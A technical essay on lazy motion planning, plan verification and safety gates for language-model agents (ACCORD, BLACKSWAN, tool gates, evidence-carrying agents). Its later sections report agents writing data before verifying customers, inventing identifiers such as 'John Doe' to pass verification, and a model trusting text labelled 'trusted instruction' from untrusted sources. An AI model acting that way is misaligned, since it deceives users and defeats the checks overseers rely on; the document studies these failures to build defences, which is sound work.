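To move a robot arm to a mug, a motion planner builds a roadmap, a graph whose points are positions of the arm and whose edges are movements between them. Finding a short path through the graph is quick, but checking whether a movement would hit something is slow because the planner has to compare the shapes of the arm and its surroundings at many points along the movement.

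Bohlin and Kavraki (2000), in *Path Planning Using Lazy PRM*, reduced the number of collision checks by assuming at first that every point and movement in the roadmap is collision-free. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, generalized the idea as LazySP. The algorithm finds the shortest path under the current assumptions and checks one or more of its unchecked edges. If an edge is blocked, LazySP sets its length to infinity, which in effect deletes it. It repeats these steps until it has checked every edge on the current shortest path.

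Take a roadmap with start S, goal G and seven edges:

| Edge | Length if clear | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 2 | Clear |
| A–D | 2 | Clear |
| S–B | 3 | Clear |
| B–D | 2 | Clear |
| D–G | 1 | Blocked |
| S–C | 4 | Clear |
| C–G | 4 | Clear |

If every edge were clear, the shortest path would be S–A–D–G, with length 5. Starting from S, the planner finds that S–A and A–D are clear and D–G is blocked. Deleting D–G also rules out S–B–D–G, which has length 6. The next candidate is S–C–G, with length 8. Both of its edges are clear, so the planner returns it after five checks in total, without checking S–B or B–D.

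If the planner starts from the goal instead, it checks D–G first and finds it blocked. It then checks C–G and S–C and returns the same path after only three checks.

The order can't change the length of the answer because LazySP never overestimates an edge. Let *w*(*e*) be the true length of edge *e*, which is infinite if the edge is blocked. (This *w* is a length, not AEC's grounded store.) Let *w*_lazy(*e*) be the length LazySP currently uses, which is the true length for checked edges and an estimate for the rest. As long as no estimate exceeds the true length, every path looks at most as long as it really is. Suppose LazySP returns path *p*, and *p*\* is a truly shortest path. Then

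len(*p*, *w*) = len(*p*, *w*_lazy) ≤ len(*p*\*, *w*_lazy) ≤ len(*p*\*, *w*).

The equality holds because LazySP has checked every edge of *p*. The first inequality holds because *p* was the shortest path under the current estimates, and the second because those estimates never exceed the true lengths. So *p* is as short as *p*\*. LazySP also eventually stops, since each round checks at least one new edge and there are finitely many. The proof works for any order of checks.

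This can greatly reduce the number of checks and the planning time. In Dellin and Srinivasa's tests with a household robot's arm, the roadmaps had between 23,404 and 28,109 edges. A standard search, which checks every edge leading out of each point it explores, checked 949 edges on average and took 270 seconds. LazySP, which checks the edges of each candidate path in order from the start, needed 64 checks and about 6 seconds.

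The guarantee covers only the roadmap and the obstacles the planner knows about. LazySP can't find a route that isn't in the roadmap, and a movement that passed the check may still hit a chair that somebody moved afterward.

### What a collision predictor can safely do

Any order of checks is safe, so a predictor can choose the order. Dellin and Srinivasa tried this with a statistical model of which edges are likely to be blocked. Before each check, the planner sampled 1,000 versions of the roadmap that agreed with the checks so far and found the shortest path in each. It then checked the edge of its current path that appeared most often in those shortest paths. On simple two-dimensional maps, this reduced the average number of checks from 27.3 to 15.6. On the robot arm problems, it needed 57 checks instead of 64, but the planner spent almost an hour choosing them. A rule that needs less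 computation, which favours edges shared by many short paths, needed 48 checks and took about as long overall as checking each path from its start.

Later systems learn from experience which edges to check. *Asymptotically Optimal Lazy Lifelong Sampling-based Algorithm for Efficient Motion Planning* (2024) describes one called STROLL, which treats the choice of edges as a series of decisions and learns a policy for them. The learned part can be as complicated as its designers like, since the only requirement, according to *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2019), is that it choose an edge on the current path.

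Suppose a predictor gives S–C a 92 percent chance of being blocked, although it is clear. If the prediction only affects the order in which edges are checked, the planner might check S–C before C–G. It finds S–C clear and returns the same path as before. But if the planner deletes S–C because of the prediction, it has no path left once it finds D–G blocked, and it reports failure even though a path of length 8 exists.

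When AEC drops the fridge plan because of its score of 0.08, it does the equivalent of deleting S–C. In LazySP's terms, deleting an unchecked edge means estimating its length as infinite. The true length of S–C is 4, so the estimate is too high and the proof no longer applies. The opposite mistake, assuming that a blocked edge is clear, leads only to some extra checks. AEC would avoid overestimating lengths if it ranked plans instead of deleting them.

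LazySP does have one advantage. Its collision checks are calculations, so it can check the far end of a path without moving the arm and keep checking until it has an answer. A household robot has to walk to the fridge to check it, so even a planner that never deletes anything by mistake can run out of steps before it finds the right plan.

A planner can also keep its guess optimistic and use predictions to favor some edges without ruling out others. *The Virtues of Laziness* (2024) plans for robots whose speed and momentum matter, and becomes less likely to try an edge as the edge's estimated chance of collision rises. An edge with an estimate of 90 percent keeps a tenth of its weight, so the planner can still return to it.

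Language models can replace the path-finding part of a lazy search. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Boomerang, in which a language model writes a whole plan, a simulator with the correct rules runs it, and any error message goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Boomerang solved 78 percent of 600 block-stacking problems, with at most 20 simulator queries per problem. Under the same limit, the best conventional planner tested solved 63 percent, and a language model that chose one action at a time solved 52 percent.

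Every plan that Boomerang returns has passed the simulator, so it shares that part of LazySP's guarantee. But LazySP's path finder always finds a remaining path if there is one. A language model may repeat a failed idea or never propose the plan that works, so Boomerang can fail on a solvable problem even though it deletes nothing.

### Working ahead of the answer

Software agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, and several recent systems use predictions to start work during the wait. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast model to guess an agent's next action and starts that action while the main model is still selecting one. The system keeps the result only if the main model selects the same action. The guesses were right up to 55 percent of the time and reduced delays by up to 20 percent. Processors have long used the same technique, starting on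 instructions before it is certain that the program will need them.

An agent can also guess what a tool will return. *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a system for training agents in which a small world model predicts a command's output while the command is running. The agent starts working out its next action from the prediction. When the real output arrives, the system keeps the agent's work only if the prediction matches it exactly. Otherwise, the agent starts that step again from the real output.

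In 47,762 attempts, the prediction matched 66.4 percent of the time and was wrong 30.5 percent of the time. In the remaining 3.1 percent, the command finished first. Predictions for commands that display a file matched 80 percent of the time, often because the agent had already seen or written the file. Predictions for the command that prints the date and time almost never matched. Task time fell by 9.3 percent for a smaller agent and 14.2 percent for a larger one.

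A larger world model made fewer mistakes but saved no more time, because its predictions took longer. Preparing for up to eight possible outputs at once made the agents 25 percent slower than preparing for one, because the extra work competed for the same processors. The method saved no time on mathematics problems, where agents used tools less and the outputs were harder to predict.

The match has to be exact because a small difference can matter. If the predicted price is $49.99 and the real one is $49.95, the texts are nearly identical, but an agent that continues from the prediction may refund the wrong amount. Montgomery and colleagues note that some earlier methods accept a prediction if its meaning is similar to that of the real output. The guess then stays in the agent's record as if it had been observed.

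Starting an action early is riskier than starting a calculation early, because the action may change something. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) allows only early actions that read information. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs early actions in separate copies of the agent's environment. It keeps a copy only if the agent then chooses exactly that action and no other action has changed the real environment's files since the copy was made. Effects that it can't confine to a copy, such as sending an email, have to wait.

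These methods work best when they predict only a few actions ahead. In the recorded runs that Chen and colleagues studied, a predicted action was right 20.9 percent of the time, but a whole chain of three actions was right only 2.4 percent of the time, and a chain of five only 1.2 percent. A wrong chain wasted some computation but did not change the real files.

A household robot could use the same approach on its way to the fridge. While the robot walks, its planner can assume that the apple is inside and work out the rest of the route. If the apple is there, the route is ready, and if not, the planner discards it. A correct prediction reduces waiting time, but the robot still has to open the fridge to check, so it makes the same number of queries.

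## The check before commitment

AEC's planner may guess as much as it needs to while narrowing the list, but its verifier doesn't use those guesses to decide whether a plan may go ahead. The verifier takes a plan *h*, the grounded store *w* and the goal *w*\*, and returns yes or no. Qu proves a lower bound on the chance that an accepted plan is feasible, but the proof assumes more than the published check provides.

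### What the verifier checks

For a plan to pass, each of its preconditions must have an entry in *w* or follow from *w* by a fixed set of inference rules. The state that the plan would produce must also satisfy the goal. In symbols,

*p* ∈ dom(*w*) or *w* ⊨ *p*, for every *p* ∈ Pre(*h*), and

Apply(*h*, *w*) satisfies *w*\*.

Here dom(*w*) is the set of predicates with an entry in *w*, and *w* ⊨ *p* means that *p* follows from *w*. Apply(*h*, *w*) is the state the verifier gets by starting from *w* and applying the effects of each action in turn.

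For plan B, suppose *w* records that the apple is on the counter, the microwave is open and the robot's hand is empty. Both of the plan's preconditions have entries in *w*. The verifier then works through the steps without executing them. After the robot takes the apple, it is holding the apple and the counter is empty. After the last step, the apple is in the microwave, which is the goal, so the plan passes.

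The inference rules save some queries. For example, if *w* records that the apple is on the counter, the one-place rule establishes that it isn't in the fridge. Qu requires the rules to be sound, meaning they never derive anything false, but allows them to miss things that follow. A missing rule leads to an extra query or a needless rejection. An unsound rule is more serious. "Anything in the fridge is cold" is false of soup that somebody has just put there, so a plan that needs cold soup would wrongly pass the check. If a rule keeps producing such errors, Qu suggests in the appendix disabling it or limiting when it applies.

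### The compatibility check

The verifier also runs a "pullback check", which AEC takes from SQ-BCP, a planner for incomplete requests, from Qu's *Teaching LLMs to Ask* (January 2026). The name comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the maps between them. In these planners, the objects are states and the maps are actions.

The check tests whether the state at the end of a plan and the state described by the goal can hold at once. In *A Category-Theoretic Approach to Neural-Symbolic Task Planning with Bidirectional Search* (Qu, Wang and Law, 2025), the program builds a combined state that meets the resource limits of both states, includes all their logical conditions, and lies in the time window they share. It then tests whether the combined state is allowed and connects to both originals. Suppose a recipe allows half a cup of sugar and two steps of the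 plan use half a cup each. Each step is within the limit, but together they use a full cup, so the plan fails.

The 2025 planner solved 96.6 percent of a set of block-stacking problems with the check and 59.3 percent without it. But a language model also predicts the state each action leads to, so the check partly compares one model output with another. It can detect that a plan contradicts the goal, but it can't detect that the apple is no longer on the counter.

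SQ-BCP adds a way to handle missing facts. A language model proposes steps and labels each precondition satisfied, violated or unknown. If a precondition is unknown, the planner first tries "bridging", adding an action that would make it true. If that fails, the planner asks the user one question, and if the answer doesn't help, it drops the step. It accepts a plan only if no preconditions remain unknown and the plan passes both the compatibility check and exact tests of resources, conditions and time.

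In Qu's worked example, the user wants to make a toy car out of a wooden table and has a saw and a ruler. Buying a kit looks best until the user says there is no budget. Cutting the table legs into wheels requires round legs, but these are square. The planner asks about a lathe, learns there isn't one, and adds a step to sand the legs round, which gives a plan that passes every check.

But sanding needs sandpaper, and the planner labels "sandpaper available" as satisfied even though the starting inventory lists only the table, the saw and the ruler, and nobody asks the user. The goal also requires the car to be safe for children, and the plan meets that condition because its last step, attaching the wheels, lists "safe for children" as an effect. The example is only an illustration, but in both places the plan relies on something a language model wrote instead of on evidence.

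The experiments show a similar weakness. Qu hid some of the required tools and ingredients in how-to articles and recipes, and a simulated user answered questions about them truthfully. SQ-BCP's plans still used missing or wrong resources in 14.9 percent of the how-to tasks and 5.8 percent of the recipes. Self-Ask, which asks questions but doesn't track preconditions, had rates of 26.0 and 15.7 percent. A model that reasoned step by step without this kind of questioning had rates of 83.2 and 64.1 percent, so most of the improvement came from asking questions. Since the simulated user never gave false answers, the remaining violations probably come from preconditions that the model omitted or mislabelled, which Qu lists as a limitation.

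### The theorem

Qu's theorem about AEC concerns a plan π to which the planner has just committed. Let *w*₀ be the grounded store at the start and *w*_final the store at the moment of commitment. *Q* is the set of predicates that gained an entry in between:

*Q* = dom(*w*_final) \ dom(*w*₀).

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The planner commits only to a plan that the verifier accepts, and the verifier reads only *w*_final.
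2. If every fact in *w*_final is correct, a plan that the verifier accepts is feasible.
3. For each *p* in *Q*, the chance that its value in *w*_final is wrong is at most ε(*p*).

Then

Pr(π is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(*p*), summed over all *p* in *Q*.

To prove this, suppose every entry in *Q* is correct. The proof assumes the initial facts are correct too, so everything in *w*_final is correct, and by the second assumption π is feasible. The plan can therefore be infeasible only if at least one entry in *Q* is wrong. The chance of that is no more than the sum of each entry's chance of being wrong, which is at most Σ ε(*p*), so the plan is feasible with probability at least 1 − Σ ε(*p*).

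If each of six queries has a 2 percent chance of error, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 1 − 6 × 0.02, or 88 percent. The theorem's bound holds even when errors occur together, such as when the same glare spoils several readings. If the errors were independent, the chance that all six answers are right would be 0.98⁶, or 88.6 percent, which is only about 0.6 percentage points higher.

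The bound weakens as facts are added to the store. With fifty new facts, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong, it falls to zero. One look into a fridge can add a dozen facts to *w*, and each adds a term even if the plan doesn't need it. A wrong entry about the milk can't affect plan B, so a tighter bound would count only the entries the verifier used.

The sum has no term for beliefs. The world model could be wrong about every predicate in the kitchen without changing the bound, because the verifier reads only *w*, and no belief can enter *w*.

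### An entry with the wrong value

The second assumption is that the verifier never accepts an infeasible plan when all its facts are correct. The check as defined doesn't guarantee this, because it only tests whether a precondition has an entry in *w*, not what value the entry has.

Suppose the robot walks to the counter to look for the apple. It finds the apple and sees that the microwave beside it is closed. The planner records both facts, so "the microwave is open" now has the value "false". Plan B needs it to be true, but the plan's preconditions still count as covered because the predicate is in dom(*w*). The computed final state still has the apple in the microwave, because applying an effect doesn't test whether the action can run. The compatibility check may not catch the problem either, since it compares the final state with the goal and the goal doesn't mention the door.

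The planning loop would normally have removed plan B by this point, but after a query, the published loop filters plans only on the queried predicate, which here was the apple's location. It will never query the microwave's predicate, because that already has an entry. The robot therefore carries the apple towards a closed door, even though every fact in *w* is correct.

The fix is to compare values. If expected(*h*, *p*) is the value that plan *h* needs for *p*, the verifier should accept the precondition only if

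(*p*, expected(*h*, *p*)) ∈ *w*, or *w* implies that *p* has that value.

The planner should also filter its plans against everything the robot sees, whether or not the planner asked for it. Qu's definition sets only a minimum for the verifier, so a program that compares values also satisfies it, and the program in the experiments may well compare values.

### Preconditions that nobody listed

The language model that writes AEC's plans also lists their preconditions. If it omits the requirement that the microwave have room for the apple, plan B can pass the check even when a casserole is already inside, and the robot won't discover the problem until it arrives. A missing rule about metal would likewise allow a plan to microwave a spoon.

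The verifier also depends on this list to catch steps in the wrong order. Suppose the model writes plan B with two steps swapped, so the robot puts the apple in the microwave before taking it from the counter. If the verifier applies only the effects, the final state has the apple both in the microwave and in the robot's hand, and the goal is met. A correct list would include "the robot is holding the apple", since no earlier step brings that about, and the plan would fail the check. But a model that got the order wrong may also leave this entry out. A safer program would store each action's preconditions separately and test them in the simulated state before applying that action's effects, as ordinary planning software does.

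Qu describes a procedure for repairing the verifier after something goes wrong, in which the planner corrects the facts, drops plans that conflict with them and tightens faulty inference rules. The procedure does not add forgotten items to the list of preconditions. The theorem assumes that this list is complete, and a fuller bound would subtract another term for the chance that it isn't.

### Facts outside the sum

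The sum has no terms for *w*₀, the facts from the first observation. If the robot records thirty facts when it first looks around the kitchen, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, including them would lower the 88 percent to 73 percent.

*Q* also leaves out any predicate that had an entry at the start, even if the robot reads it again later. Suppose the robot first records that the fridge is closed. It then sends the command to open the door, the door sticks, and the camera misreads it as open. This error has no term in the sum because "the fridge is open" was already in dom(*w*₀). Also, a fact that was correct when the robot recorded it may no longer be true when the robot acts.

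### What a 2 percent error rate allows

The planner commits only after the answers support the plan, and the share of errors among such answers can be much larger than the query's overall error rate. Reading ε(*p*) as the overall rate, which could be measured by testing the robot's camera, can therefore understate the risk of error at commitment.

Suppose a plan has one unknown precondition, which holds in 5 percent of kitchens. The query gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, whether or not the precondition holds. In 10,000 kitchens, the results would be as follows.

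| | Reads "true", so the planner commits | Reads "false", so it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition holds (500 kitchens) | 490 | 10 |
| Precondition doesn't hold (9,500 kitchens) | 190 | 9,310 |

The planner commits 680 times, and 190 of those commitments are mistakes. As a formula,

Pr(wrong | reads "true") = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28 percent.

With ε at 2 percent, a committed plan is feasible 72 percent of the time, although the theorem appears to guarantee at least 98 percent.

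The theorem holds if ε(*p*) means the chance that the entry is wrong *given that the planner has committed*. Qu's wording allows this reading, since Qu defines *w*_final as the store at the moment of commitment. In the example, ε is then 28 percent and the bound is 72 percent, which is exactly right. But testing the camera is no longer enough to determine ε, which also depends on how often the preconditions of proposed plans hold.

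Alternatively, one can keep the 2 percent and weaken the conclusion. The chance that a run *ends in commitment to an infeasible plan* is at most Σ ε(*p*). In the example this happens in 190 of 10,000 runs, or 1.9 percent. Dividing by the chance that the planner commits at all turns this into a bound on committed plans:

Pr(infeasible | commits) ≤ Σ ε(*p*) / Pr(commits).

This has little effect on a planner that commits in 95 percent of its runs. With six queries at 2 percent each, the bound on infeasible plans rises from 12 to 12.6 percent. The planner in the example commits in only 6.8 percent of its runs, so its bound is 29 percent.

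Predictions therefore affect how reliable a committed plan is, even though the theorem has no term for them. If the world model sends the robot first to a place that has an 80 percent chance of holding the apple, an apparent sighting there is wrong only about 0.5 percent of the time. If a poor model sends it to a place with a 5 percent chance, an apparent sighting with the same camera is wrong 28 percent of the time. If the robot looks again there and also detects the apple the second time, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.8 percent, provided the errors in the two looks are independent.

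### When every check confirms a mistake

A second look can catch a misreading but not a problem that nobody thought to look for. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that any check that only looks for support has this weakness. In its example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent confirms the amount and confirms the guest list on the invitation. Both are right, but the agent also charges a guest who had cancelled by message.

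The main example of a confirming method is *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). It pauses an agent before every "write", an action that changes something, such as sending money. A second copy of the language model then reviews the proposed write. It can reread what the agent has already seen and make read-only queries, which look things up without changing them. It checks the wording of the request and any assumptions the agent has made, such as which "John" the user meant, and then approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the reviewer is supposed to pass on only evidence, never its own opinion, so that the agent doesn't treat the reviewer's guess as a fact.

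Jiang and colleagues tested ACCORD on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests across nine simulated apps, including email, phone and shopping. On the harder tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0 to 62.6 percent. Having the model review its own actions without gathering evidence lowered the rate slightly, from 42.0 to 40.1 percent. Most of ACCORD's gain came from simply instructing the model to explore the apps first and to read content before acting on it, which alone raised the rate to 60.4 percent. The separate reviewer added only 2.2 points on the harder tasks, compared with 6 points on the easier ones.

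On ALFWorld, ACCORD's second model writes the agent a report of the current state instead of giving a verdict. The report leaves out anything the agent only inferred, so it plays much the same role as *w*. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the success rate from 70.6 to 78.0 percent.

ACCORD and AEC treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If AEC's verifier finds no entry for a precondition and can't infer it, the plan fails. ACCORD's instructions tell the reviewer to approve an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct. An agent that had to prove everything about an email account would never send an email, but ACCORD's rule also means that a reviewer who looks in the wrong place and finds nothing will approve the action.

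### Looking for reasons not to act

BLACKSWAN, the method Oh and colleagues propose, instead looks for ways the action could be wrong. The name refers to Karl Popper's point that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

Before each write, the language model predicts what the action will accomplish, then lists up to five specific ways that prediction could fail. The instructions suggest considering whether the action might affect the wrong object, miss some of the objects, use a wrong value, conflict with something already in the account, or leave out part of the request. The model must complete the list before testing it with up to 50 read-only queries. It must mark each possible failure as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, where "deferred" means that no available evidence can settle it.

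A confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent writes a new action using the evidence it has found. Dismissed and deferred suspicions don't block anything. When the agent declares the whole task finished, the model instead lists parts of the request that may still be undone.

Fixing the list in advance is meant to stop the model from choosing easy questions. A model that generates questions while reading can settle on those it has already answered, much as a scientist could choose a hypothesis after seeing the data.

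In one AppWorld task, the user's coworkers have cancelled some meetings by email, and the agent has to turn off the matching alarms. With both ACCORD and BLACKSWAN, the agent searched for "cancel meeting", found two cancellations and turned off those alarms. ACCORD's reviewer then searched for "cancel", found the same two cancellations and some irrelevant messages, and approved the task as complete. BLACKSWAN's list included the possibility that somebody had cancelled in other words. A search for phrases such as "cannot make" found an email from a third coworker with the subject "Skip this time?", and the alarm for that meeting was still on.

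Another user asks whether they have returned a crescent wrench this month or last. The agent finds no returned product with "crescent wrench" in its name and proposes to answer no. ACCORD's reviewer repeated the search and found a returned "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", but approved the answer because the name doesn't contain "crescent". With BLACKSWAN, the model also had this item, but flagged that it might be a crescent wrench under another name. It then looked the item up in the shop's catalogue and found "crescent wrench" listed as its product type.

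BLACKSWAN performs much better overall. The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed, averaged over three runs. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers. The last column gives the cost of all the text the model read and wrote on the harder tasks with thinking on.

| Method | Easier tasks, thinking | Harder tasks, thinking | Harder tasks, no thinking | Relative cost |
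|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 1 |
| ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% | 55.0% | 2.7 |
| BLACKSWAN | 88.3% | 84.7% | 81.5% | 9.4 |

Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description because its code wasn't public. Their version may be somewhat weak in this comparison, where each agent saw one worked example. ACCORD's own paper reports that it completed 69.8 percent of the harder tasks with the same model, and the rebuilt version completed 71.9 percent with three examples. BLACKSWAN is still almost 13 points ahead of that. BLACKSWAN also improved the results of all four other models tested, while ACCORD improved only one. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, ACCORD lowered the share of harder tasks completed from 12.2 to 8.6 percent, while BLACKSWAN raised it to 27.6 percent.

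Another experiment suggests that looking for errors explains only part of the lead. Oh and colleagues varied two features of BLACKSWAN on the harder tasks, with the model's thinking turned off. The model either looked for ways the action could be wrong or identified what had to be true, and it either wrote these points down before testing or kept them implicit.

| | List written first | No written list |
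|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong added 5.6 points when there was a written list, but the direction of the question made almost no difference without one. Changing both features together added 9 points, about a third of BLACKSWAN's lead over ACCORD in the main comparison with thinking turned off. Much of the rest probably comes from other parts of the system, such as requiring the agent to read the documentation for an app's functions before using them and to match each part of the request to a function.

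BLACKSWAN also intervened more often than ACCORD, rejecting 54.4 percent of the actions it checked compared with 8.4 percent. Rejecting more actions is not better in itself, but BLACKSWAN was better at telling failures from successes at the most important moment, when the agent declares the task finished. It rejected that declaration in 20.7 percent of the tasks that failed and 2.9 percent of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected it more often in tasks that succeeded (4.1 percent) than in tasks that failed (1.8 percent). In more than half of ACCORD's failures, none of the reviewer's queries reached the app where the mistake was, compared with 11.3 percent of BLACKSWAN's.

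### Guesses that lead to evidence

BLACKSWAN relies heavily on predictions, including the expected effect of an action and each suspicion. When the model wrote "Somebody may have cancelled in other words", it was guessing without evidence. The agent used the guess to decide what to search for, and it changed the plan because of the email it found. If nobody else had cancelled, the agent would have wasted a search.

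BLACKSWAN uses predictions more safely than AEC's pruning does, because a suspicion can't block an action until an observation confirms it. In AEC, a confident belief in *ŵ* can delete a feasible plan before any observation has checked that belief. But BLACKSWAN also requires less than AEC before it runs an action. It lets an action run with deferred suspicions, and if three rewrites in a row fail to remove a confirmed problem, it runs the last version anyway, so no theorem like Qu's could hold for it.

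A planner could use suspicions to fill the gaps in AEC's list of preconditions. Before calling the verifier, it would ask a language model how the leading plan could fail, and add each possibility that the robot can test to the facts it still has to query. For plan B, the model might suggest that the microwave is full. The robot would then look inside before committing and find the casserole, which would count against the plan. The list could still be incomplete, but a model asked specifically for problems seems more likely to suggest a full microwave than one listing preconditions for a plan it has just written.

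The planner would also need a policy for suspicions it can't test, based on how bad the failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. If it rejected every plan with an unresolved suspicion, the robot would never act, since a language model can always generate another. Ignoring all of them would be reckless when the next action is a large payment. When a person is available, the planner can ask them.

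## Keeping the two apart in agents built on language models

AEC's verifier can ignore beliefs because the program stores them separately from the facts. An agent built on a language model usually has no such separation. Before each step, its program joins the user's request, the tool results and the model's earlier outputs into one long input string, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In that string, "the apple is on the counter" looks the same whether a camera detected the apple or the model predicted it.

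### One stream of text

A program can label each sentence "observed" or "predicted". But the model also writes text, so it can label a guess "observed". It may also ignore the labels, much as the agents in SAFEACTBENCH ignored a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety.

A model may correctly classify a statement as false and still use it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials with twelve models, in which an outside source proposed an answer to a problem. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127. The researchers tested separately whether a model could judge a proposed answer and whether it adopted that answer when solving the problem. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time.

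Kawada and Kellis also found that they could read the verdict from a Llama model's internal activity, but altering it there left the answer almost unchanged. In a Gemma model, altering it did change the answer. So even if a model distinguishes its guesses from its observations internally, that distinction may have no effect on what it does.

A rule that exists only in the prompt therefore depends on the model to apply it. A program outside the model can enforce the rule even if the model ignores it, because a language model can't send money or open a fridge by itself. It can only write a request, which the program executes or refuses.

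### Where to put the rule

The program can still apply the rule in the wrong place. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared two options in customer service at a simulated bank, where the agent had to verify a customer's identity before writing any data.

The phase controller moved the agent through fixed phases, such as greeting, verification, planning and execution, and allowed only certain tools in each. When the agent entered the execution phase, the controller checked that the customer was verified. The tool gate let the agent work in any order, but intercepted every write attempted before a successful verification and returned an instruction to verify first. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

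| Agent | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Phase controller | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Tool gate | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the tool gate, none of the agent's 467 writes came before verification. This follows from the gate's design, so the more informative result is that task success didn't fall, though its small rise is within the noise. The extra cost came partly from longer conversations. Lim and colleagues ran each task once, with one model, and put all the necessary bank documents in the prompt, so the balance between task success and cost might differ in other settings.

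The phase controller failed because it had to infer the phase from the conversation, and the program in effect treated that inference as a fact. When the inference was wrong, the agent could make a write that the check never examined. Limiting the tools in each phase probably also contributed to the low success rate, since an agent in the wrong phase may be unable to use a tool it needs.

Written instructions helped some models but didn't guarantee correct behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a write too early in 41.7 percent of tasks. Adding three files of instructions to its prompt reduced this to 15.6 percent, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 percent.

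The tool gate is only as reliable as the verification it requires. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who was reluctant to give personal details. The agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted them. A gate that checked only whether verification had succeeded would have allowed the agent's next write. Invented identifiers accounted for most of the violations in the shop tasks.

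Sah and colleagues had a second copy of the agent's model review each action. In one setting it caught 94 percent of the forbidden actions, but in every setting the agents completed at most 5.3 percent of tasks without a violation. Without a reviewer the figure was at most 2.6 percent, so this is weak evidence that checking prevents agents from finishing their work. The models were also small, and after three rejections the program ran the last proposed action anyway. In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note that the finding rests on this one study. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the model's judgement with a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't received during the session.

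### Evidence-carrying agents

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) extends the gate from one precondition to every fact an action depends on. Its "evidence-carrying" agents work with web pages, documents and screenshots, and each action goes through four steps.

1. The model proposes an action, such as clicking a button marked "Pay".
2. A schema, which is a fixed list for each kind of action, gives the predicates that must hold. For a click, the button must exist at that position, match the task and come from a safe source.
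3. Separate checkers examine the page's code, the text in the screenshot and the description that browsers provide for screen readers. They issue a certificate for each predicate they can support.
4. A fixed program, the gate, compares the certificates with the schema and decides whether to allow the action, ask the user or block it.

A certificate records the kind of fact, its value, its place on the screen, its source, the checker, the checker's confidence, the time and a trust label. It doesn't state that the fact is true. For example, a checker may certify with confidence 0.93 that an invoice contains the words "Pay Vendor A", and label the words untrusted. The certificate is evidence that the words are on the invoice, but not that anyone should pay the vendor.

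The gate allows an action only if every predicate in the schema has a certificate of the right kind, with enough confidence and trust. The model's own text never counts as a certificate. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate prompts the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

Zhang and colleagues bound the chance that an unsupported claim gets an action *a* through the gate when the right decision was to ask or block:

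Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema(*a*) + δ_impl(*a*) + Σ ε(*p*), summed over all *p* in *U*(*a*).

Here δ_schema is the chance that the schema omits a predicate that matters, and δ_impl is the chance that a programming fault lets the action bypass the gate. *U*(*a*) is the set of predicates in the schema that lack real support, and ε(*p*) is the chance that a checker wrongly certifies *p*. If the schema is complete and nothing bypasses the gate, an unsupported action can pass only if a checker makes a mistake. The bound is the sum of the chances of these three kinds of failure.

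Suppose δ_schema is 3 percent, δ_impl is 0.5 percent, and the action has two unsupported predicates, each with a 1 percent chance of a false certificate. The bound is then 5.5 percent. But the gate requires a certificate for every predicate, so both false certificates would have to appear at once. The chance of that is at most the smaller of their two probabilities, here 1 percent, so the bound could be tightened to 4.5 percent.

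AEC's theorem has no term for omitted preconditions or programming faults, so this bound covers more ways to fail. It also avoids the problem with AEC's 2 percent error rate, because it concerns only actions that shouldn't run. But for the same reason, it doesn't give the share of *allowed* actions that are mistakes, which depends on how often the model proposes bad actions.

### What the gate stopped and what it cost

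In an audit of 500 recorded tasks, Zhang and colleagues found 1,103 unsupported claims that mattered to whether an action should run. All 1,103 led to unsafe actions in agents without a defence. That number fell to 547 (49.6 percent) with safety instructions in the prompt and to zero with the gate.

The audit applied a single set of labelling rules, and nobody compared its labels with independent human annotators' labels. But Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to relabel 150 of the claims from their wording alone. The model agreed that the claim mattered in 95.3 percent of cases, but agreed about whether the claim had trusted support in only a third. It tended to accept claims that contained phrases such as "trusted instruction", even when the evidence came from an untrusted document. Labels inside the text are unreliable because of the same weakness.

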